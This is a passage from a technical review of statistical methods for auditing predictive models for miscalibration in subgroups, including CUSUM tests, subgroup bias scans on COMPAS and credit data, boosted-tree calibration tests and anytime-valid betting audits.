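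Splitting leaves less data for the test, so the paper recommends using just enough training data for a reasonable residual model and keeping the rest for testing. Its cross-validated version uses every case for both training and testing. It divides the data into several folds and predicts the residuals in each fold with models trained on the others. Each test case's outcome then affects the residual models for other folds, so the exact argument no longer works. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and it requires that, as the data grow, residual models fitted to different training samples give nearly the same predictions, even if those predictions are wrong. In a simulation, the Type I error stayed within its limit even with 100 cases.

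### Simulations and a hospital model

Feng and colleagues simulated cases with ten features, in which about 9% followed a different risk formula from the rest. They audited a logistic regression, which could not represent this exception. They also audited a random forest, which averages many decision trees and could represent the exception only approximately. In 100 runs per setting, the CUSUM test had more power than all four alternatives at every sample size and tolerance. Tests that ordered cases only by score, including a version of Hosmer and Lemeshow's, did worst.

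The method is meant for small groups, but the errors in these simulations were widespread. They exceeded a tolerance of 0.025 in 60% of cases for the logistic regression and 80% for the random forest. With a tolerance of 0.075, the shares were still 25% and 30%.

The simulations also show why it helps to use more than one kind of residual model. Random forests were usually best at finding the errors of the logistic regression. Logistic regression with products of features did better at finding the errors of the audited random forest as the sample grew, because another forest tends to miss the same patterns as the first.

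In a real audit, the researchers trained a random forest on 250,000 patients of a San Francisco hospital to predict death within a year. They tested it on 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 other patients, with a tolerance of 0.025, and repeated this for 40 random divisions of the data. They searched only for groups defined by demographic variables and the score. The test found strong evidence that the model understated some patients' risk, and no clear evidence that it overstated anyone's. Its rejection rate reached 100%. The paper describes this as more than five times the rate of the other methods in one place and more than double in another. Forty rejections in 40 independent runs would still be compatible with a power of 93%.

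### Scanning for the most anomalous group

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search for groups and test them on the same data, and correct for the search by simulating it. A group is defined by any set of allowed values for each feature, such as "aged 18 to 25 or over 60, and living in one of these three cities". Four features with five values each give almost a million such groups.

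Their score for a group S compares the model's probabilities with an alternative in which the odds of the event are q times as high for everyone in the group:

score(S) = max over q of Σ [ yᵢ log q − log(1 − fᵢ + q fᵢ) ]

The sum covers the cases in S. If the event happens to 65 of 100 people with a predicted probability of 0.5, the best q is 65/35 and the score is 4.6. The count of 65 is three standard deviations above the expected 50, and the score is close to half the square of three, or 4.5. Like the standardised Kuiper statistic, the score therefore depends on the group's size as well as its calibration error.

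With the choices for all other features fixed, the algorithm can quickly find the best set of values for one feature by putting the values in a certain order and adding them one at a time. For the 50 states, this means checking about 50 sets instead of 2⁵⁰. The algorithm does this for each feature in turn until the score stops rising. It may stop at a group that is only locally the best, so later versions restart it from many random groups.

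To get a p-value, Zhang and Neill redraw all the outcomes and repeat the search. The p-value is valid even if the search misses the best group, as long as they search the real and redrawn data in the same way.

They applied the scan to 6,172 defendants with COMPAS risk scores, after converting the scores to probabilities. Defendants with more than five prior offences reoffended at a rate of 72%, compared with a predicted 60%. After adding prior offences to the model, they scanned again and found two more groups:

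| Group | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 | below 0.005 |
| Women charged with misdemeanours, with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.035 |

The gap for the women is about five standard deviations. If someone had named this group in advance, the p-value would have been below one in a million, but accounting for the search raises it to 0.035. In other applications, Zhang and Neill held out half of the data. The errors in the significant groups had the same sign in the held-out half but were smaller, as expected from the selection bias described earlier.

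Miscalibration in even a small group can substantially change which cases a model ranks highest. In a set of credit records, the scan found 825 borrowers, 1.7% of the total, with a predicted default rate of 90% and an actual rate of 79%. They made up 470 of the 496 borrowers whom the model ranked as the riskiest 1%. If their odds had been corrected, only 286 of them would have been in the top 1%.

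*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) instead compares subgroups of a protected class with similar people outside the class. Its conditional bias scan searches for a subgroup whose results differ from those of the similar people, and uses a permutation test to account for the search. Only some versions of the scan test calibration, by checking whether people with the same score and features have the same outcome rate inside and outside the class.

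For COMPAS, these versions found no significant error for Black defendants. But among men with at most five prior offences, those aged 25 or over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. The scores had seemed well calibrated when the researchers compared all older defendants with all younger ones. In 100 partly simulated data sets, the scan recovered the groups with artificial errors more accurately than two existing methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. This advantage largely disappeared when the error affected the whole protected class. The method has to estimate what the outcomes would be without bias, and Boxer and colleagues warn that poor estimates can hide real errors.

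### A single test function from boosted trees

Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, avoids the correction for multiple comparisons by testing only one pattern of errors. The data are in three parts. The first is the data used to fit the audited model. On the first and second parts together, Gatti fits a benchmark that adds up many small decision trees. Each case in the third part then gets a sign g, which is +1 if the benchmark's prediction is above the model's and −1 if it is below. The test statistic is the average of the signed residuals divided by its standard error:

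Z̄ / √(S²/n), where Zᵢ = g(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here S² is the sample variance of the Zᵢ, and n is the number of cases in the third part. If the model is strongly calibrated, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, so no simulation is needed.

Gatti used artificial records of 500,000 Swiss car-insurance policies, for which the true claim rates are known. The outcome is a number of claims, not a yes-or-no event. Gatti simulated 100 data sets and tested both strong calibration and ordinary calibration, which concerns only the average outcome at each predicted rate. With 60% of the data in the first part, some of the rejection counts were:

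| Model | Strong calibration | Ordinary calibration |
|---|---|---|
| True claim rates | 2 | 1 |
| Same rate for everyone | 100 | 4 |
| Generalised linear model | 100 | 100 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 100 | 46 |
| Neural network | 100 | 100 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 100 | 65 |

For the model that gives everyone the same rate, the two tests clearly separate strong from ordinary calibration. The test for strong calibration rejected all 13 incorrect models in all 100 data sets, while an earlier test based on calibration bands rejected nine of them in fewer than 30 of those data sets. Isotonic regression repairs only some of the ordinary calibration error.

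This power is impressive, but the third part contained 100,000 policies, and the test has no tolerance for small errors. With that much data, a rejection mainly shows that the fitted model isn't exactly right.

Using every case also dilutes errors in small groups. Suppose 10,000 test cases have scores near 0.5, and the scores are 0.2 too low for 5% of them and correct for the rest. If the benchmark's predicted signs are right in the small group and random elsewhere, the average signed residual is 0.01, only two standard deviations from zero. Within the small group alone, the average is 0.2, almost nine standard deviations from zero. A CUSUM test can detect this error if the residual model ranks these cases near the top. Gatti notes that the test function could also take the size of the predicted errors into account.

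### Choosing cases during the audit

The tests above assume that the outcomes have already been collected. Checking a language model's output may require an expert to read every answer, so auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases and pick later ones from areas where they have already found mistakes. They may also stop as soon as the result seems clear. This makes ordinary p-values invalid. Someone who recalculates the p-value after every case and stops when it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis.

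*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the p-value with an e-process, which we can think of as the wealth of an auditor who starts with 1 and bets against the model. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a sequence of e-values that keeps this property whenever the auditor decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level once the wealth reaches 20.

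The null hypothesis is that every group above a minimum size has an average performance of at least q. Performance here means accuracy or another such measure, not calibration. In each round, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and multiplies the wealth by a likelihood ratio. Suppose q is 0.85 and the auditor bets that the accuracy is 0.65. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a right answer by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. The expected multiplier is 1 if the group's accuracy is exactly 0.85, and less than 1 if it is higher. The wealth starts at 1, and the audit ends when it reaches 20. Four wrong answers in a row would end the audit by raising the wealth to about 30. If the group's accuracy is 0.5, reaching 20 takes about ten cases on average.

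The auditor may use all earlier results to choose the next group and bet, because under the null hypothesis no available group has an expected multiplier above 1, so no strategy can make the expected wealth grow. The auditor only has to choose before seeing the next outcome and draw the case at random from a group that is large enough. Picking out individual cases that look difficult would test a different hypothesis.

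The best version in the experiments adjusts its bets to the error rates seen so far. It also divides the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, so that it doesn't lose all of it in the early rounds, while it is still learning where the errors are.

One experiment simulated right and wrong answers to 448 difficult science questions. The required accuracy was 0.85, and auditors could use at most 250 cases. In some settings, accuracy in chemistry was below the requirement. Over 100 runs per setting, adaptive auditors detected this problem much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor given the location of the errors could finish in 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a bad group when there was none.

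In the other main experiment, a language model extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories were below the required 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, but it learned to sample the least accurate ones more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency.

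Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a bad group within a set number of cases. A model passes the audit if the data reject this hypothesis. But passing a weak audit is little evidence that a model has no bad group. In the first experiment, auditors with a fixed plan often passed models that had one.

The betting idea also works for calibration. An auditor could multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(Y − f(X)), with a λ between −1 and 1 chosen before seeing the outcome. For a score of 0.3 and a λ of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.35 if the event happens and 0.85 if it does not. If the score is correct, the multiplier averages 1. If everyone in a group has a score of 0.5 but the true rate is 0.7, the best fixed λ is 0.8, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 36 cases on average.

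### From a rejection to a description

A rejection by these tests shows that the model is wrong for some group, but often identifies that group only roughly. In the CUSUM test, the group consists of everyone whose predicted residual is above a threshold, and the model that predicts the residuals may be a forest of hundreds of trees. The position of the highest point indicates the group's size. To see which features matter, Feng and colleagues shuffle the values of one feature at a time and measure how far the test statistic falls.

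In the hospital audit, age and the model's own score mattered most. Calibration curves then showed that the model understated the risk for patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. This description is useful, but the test's guarantee does not cover it because the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data.

The one-sided test with a single split supports a more limited claim about particular groups. With at least 95% probability, every set of top-ranked cases whose running total exceeds the critical value comes from a group that includes some people whose risk is understated by more than δ. The argument with shared random numbers proves this too, because it applies to any group without such people. But such a group may also include many people whose scores are correct.

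Scans return a readable rule, but its details may reflect noise. It is hard to see why COMPAS would overstate the risk for women with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not for those with scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. Zhang and Neill penalize complicated groups to reduce such details, but this rule remained even with the penalty. The betting test does not need to identify the worst group, and its wealth may come from several groups that the auditor tried in turn.

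An auditor who wants to name the group can turn the rough description into a simple rule, such as "women charged with misdemeanours", and measure the group's error on new cases. With 200 new cases and scores near 0.4, a 95% interval for the mean residual extends about 0.07 on either side, which is narrow enough to distinguish an error of 0.17 from zero.
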